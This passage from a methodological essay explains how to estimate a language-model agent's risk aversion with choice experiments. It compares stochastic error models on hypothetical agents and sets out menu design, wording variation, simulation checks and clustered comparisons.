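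The second figure is misleading if the thousand answers all come from one prompt, because repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about a preference that is supposed to hold across prompts. Suppose the agent's r varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 5,000 answers to a single wording, the researcher knows r for that wording to within about 0.006, but the estimate could easily be 0.2 away from the agent's average across wordings. If the researcher divides the 5,000 answers among 20 wordings, the standard error of the average is about 0.045.

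### Four agents that look alike

Even a very large number of answers may not separate the error models if the menus are badly chosen. The table shows four hypothetical agents, all with CRRA utility. The first is the random-parameter agent just described. The other three follow ordinary logit, contextual utility and a trembling-hand model, each with parameters fitted to the first agent's choices on the first five menus.

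| Menu | Random-parameter plus tremble (r = 0.40, λ = 6, e = 0.02) | Ordinary logit (r = 0.37, λ = 1.44) | Contextual utility (r = 0.37, λ = 27.7) | Trembling hand (r from 0.31 to 0.46, e = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against $2: chooses X | 86% | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| X against $3: chooses X | 59% | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| X against $4: chooses X | 37% | 40% | 40% | 26% |
| X against $5: chooses X | 23% | 22% | 22% | 26% |
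| X against $6: chooses X | 14% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Average safe share, first five menus | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| $5 against $6: chooses $5 | 2% | 32% | 0% | 26% |
| X against $3, payoffs times ten: chooses X | 59% | 89% | 62% | 74% |
| X against $5, payoffs times ten: chooses X | 23% | 0.5% | 22% | 26% |
| Sure $10 against even odds of $8 or $12: gambles | 10% | 49% | 37% | 26% |
| Sure $10 against even odds of $2 or $18: gambles | 10% | 28% | 8% | 26% |

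On the first five menus, all four agents choose the sure amount about 55% of the time, so a count of safe choices would not distinguish them. Looking at each menu separately reveals the trembling-hand agent, because its choice rate jumps between $3 and $4 instead of falling gradually. The choice rates of the logit and random-parameter agents never differ by more than four percentage points. The two Fechner agents, ordinary logit and contextual utility, have the same choice rates on these menus because the best and worst payoffs are always $60 and $1, so dividing by the utility range only changes λ.

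The ordinary logit model quickly fails on dominated and scaled menus. On average, one choice between $5 and $6 distinguishes logit from the random-parameter model about as well as 120 answers spread over the first five menus. Contextual utility passes, or nearly passes, both tests. It predicts almost no dominated choices, and a small tremble would account for the remaining 2%.

Menus whose options have equal expected values can separate contextual utility from the random-parameter model. The crossover on these menus is at r = 0, however far apart the gamble's payoffs are. A random-parameter agent therefore gambles only when it draws an r below zero or trembles, which happens 10% of the time for both the narrow gamble and the wide one. The contextual-utility agent takes the narrow gamble much more often than the wide one. Bruner's third list could provide a similar test with people, since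 the difference in risk varies from pair to pair.

Despite these differences, ordinary logit and contextual utility both estimate r at 0.37 when the true value is 0.40. The crossovers lie on both sides of the agent's r, so any reasonable error model will estimate it well. Choosing the wrong error model has little effect on the accuracy of this estimate but makes predictions about other menus much less accurate.

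### Running the experiment on a language model agent

A researcher could first run a short pilot that covers a wide range of crossovers, to find roughly where the agent switches from the gamble to the sure amount. The main experiment can then use about 20 menus. Fifteen of these could be five menus near the switching point, each repeated at three levels of stakes. The other five could be two menus in which one option dominates the other, two in which the options have equal expected values, and one in which the sure amount is far better than the gamble.

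Each menu should appear in both orders, so that the researcher can estimate position bias instead of counting it as noise. With 20 menus, two orders, ten wordings and ten answers to each version, the experiment needs 20 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 answers. Every answer should come from a fresh session, because an agent that can see its earlier choices may try to balance them. The wordings should differ in format, such as a sentence or a table, as well as in word choice. If the budget allows more answers, extra wordings are usually more useful than extra repetitions.

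Before collecting the data, the researcher should simulate the whole experiment with agents whose r is known. For each rival error model, this means generating several hundred artificial data sets with the planned menus and numbers of answers, then fitting every model to every data set. The simulations should include position bias and differences between wordings, since real data will contain both. They answer two questions:

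- Does the estimator recover the true r, and do its 95% intervals contain that value about 95% of the time?
- How often does the true model win the planned comparison on held-out menus?

Wilcox's simulations show why it matters whether an experiment can tell the error models apart. If the true model often loses the comparison in simulated data, the experiment needs more answers or better menus. Without them, finding that logit fits best, for example, would be weak evidence that logit is the true model.

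The models worth fitting are the random-parameter model, ordinary logit, contextual utility and the trembling-hand model. The first three should all include a tremble so that a single dominated choice doesn't rule any of them out, and all four should have a term for position. The researcher can fit them to the answers at the two lower levels of stakes and then use each to predict the answers at the highest level. Holding out a few wordings is also worthwhile, because a model could predict answers at new stakes well and still fail when the question is worded differently.

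To compare two error models, the researcher calculates the difference in log-likelihood for each held-out answer. Treating these differences as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. In the pooled estimates for people, Wilcox treated all of one person's choices as a single observation when calculating standard errors. The equivalent for a language model is to cluster the answers by prompt. Clustering by menu is also necessary, because an unusual menu can affect the answers under every wording. One simple method is to resample whole wordings and whole menus, refit the models each time, and see how much the results change. With only ten wordings, the resulting confidence interval will be rough.

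Some agents will give the same answer nearly every time. Smaller steps between the sure amounts may then reveal variation near the switching point. If they don't, the data can't distinguish the error models, and the researcher should report the range of r between the two nearest crossovers.

If the agent answers in one token and its scores are available, the researcher can skip much of the sampling and compare the error models directly on the score gaps. The researcher still needs the different wordings and held-out menus.

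### A default, and when to depart from it

A random-parameter model with a tremble is the best default when there is one risk coefficient, r, and preference on each menu switches only once as r rises. The model is monotone, its estimates don't depend on the unit of money, and both of its noise parameters are easy to interpret.

The main reason for this default is that its estimates are easy to interpret. Choosing it doesn't require assuming that a language model really draws a new r before each choice. Contextual utility predicted the choices of Hey and Orme's participants better, so it should be the first alternative to try, and the researcher should use it if it clearly predicts choices on held-out menus better.

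The case for Fechner models is stronger when preferences have several parameters, such as r, loss aversion and probability weighting. A random-parameter model then needs a joint distribution for all the parameters that vary, and the choice of distribution affects the results. Choosing one was difficult even for Wilcox, whose data had only four payoffs. Suppose the utilities of £0, £10, £20 and £30 are 0, 1, 1 + g and 1 + g + h, where g and h are positive random numbers. In three of the four groups of menus, choices depend on g, g + h or h/g, which all have standard distributions if g and h are independent gamma variables with the same scale. In the fourth group, which pays £0, £20 or £30, choices depend on h/(1 + g). Wilcox knew of no joint distribution that would make all four tractable, and so left out this group, a quarter of the data. Researchers can avoid the algebra by simulating thousands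 of draws, but they still have to justify the distribution.

Fechner models also suit menus with many options, because the logit formula extends easily from two options to ten. In a random-parameter model, an option that isn't the best at any value of r can be chosen only through a tremble, so the model needs a further assumption about how often a tremble selects each option. If an agent often picks a reasonable second-best option, a Fechner model will usually describe its choices more naturally.

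#### Ranking agents

To rank agents by risk aversion, the researcher should give them all the same menus and estimate a separate r, λ and tremble rate for each. The crossovers have to span the agents' whole range of r, or the estimates for the most and least risk-averse agents will depend mostly on the formula. The researcher can then repeat the ranking with contextual utility and with a logit model in which each agent has its own λ. The data don't support ranking two agents if they change places, or if the difference between them is small compared with the variation between wordings.

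The main mistake to avoid is fitting a single logit λ to all agents. Wilcox analysed another experiment by Hey, in which 53 people made 500 choices each, and estimated r and λ separately for each person. The logarithm of λ rose by about 4.24 for each unit of r, which means λ grew by a factor of about 70. Much of this increase reflects the way the scale of CRRA utility shrinks as r rises. A shared λ could not adjust for that change in scale, so it would distort the estimates of r.

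#### Predicting choices at higher stakes

The error model matters most when the researcher wants to predict choices at higher stakes. In the table, the ordinary logit model matched the original choice between X and $5 almost perfectly, but when the payoffs were ten times larger it predicted that the agent would choose X 0.5% of the time instead of 23%. The researcher can estimate how noise changes with the stakes by replacing λ in the logit model with λt^(−k), where t is the factor that multiplies the payoffs. If k = 0, this is ordinary logit. If k = 1 − r, choice rates don't change with the stakes, as in the random-parameter model and contextual utility. Two levels of stakes are enough to estimate k, and with a third the researcher can test whether k is constant.

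This adjustment won't help if r changes with the stakes. To check, the researcher can find the sure amount at which the agent chooses X half the time. Under CRRA, this amount should grow in proportion to the payoffs. If it grows more slowly, the agent is becoming more risk-averse, and the researcher needs a different utility function. When the stakes of interest are far beyond what the experiment can test, it's better to report the predictions of several models that fit well than to choose one.

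#### Describing one agent

For describing a single agent, the choice rates are often more informative than any one parameter. A useful report would give the sure amount at which the agent is indifferent to each gamble, how quickly its choices change around that amount, how often it picks dominated options, and how much these vary with wording and stakes. An estimate of r can summarise the result if it stays roughly the same across the menus.

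A researcher with only a hundred or so answers may do better to report the share of safe choices on a stated set of menus. In Wilcox's simulations of logit agents, that share predicted new choices better than the fitted model did.
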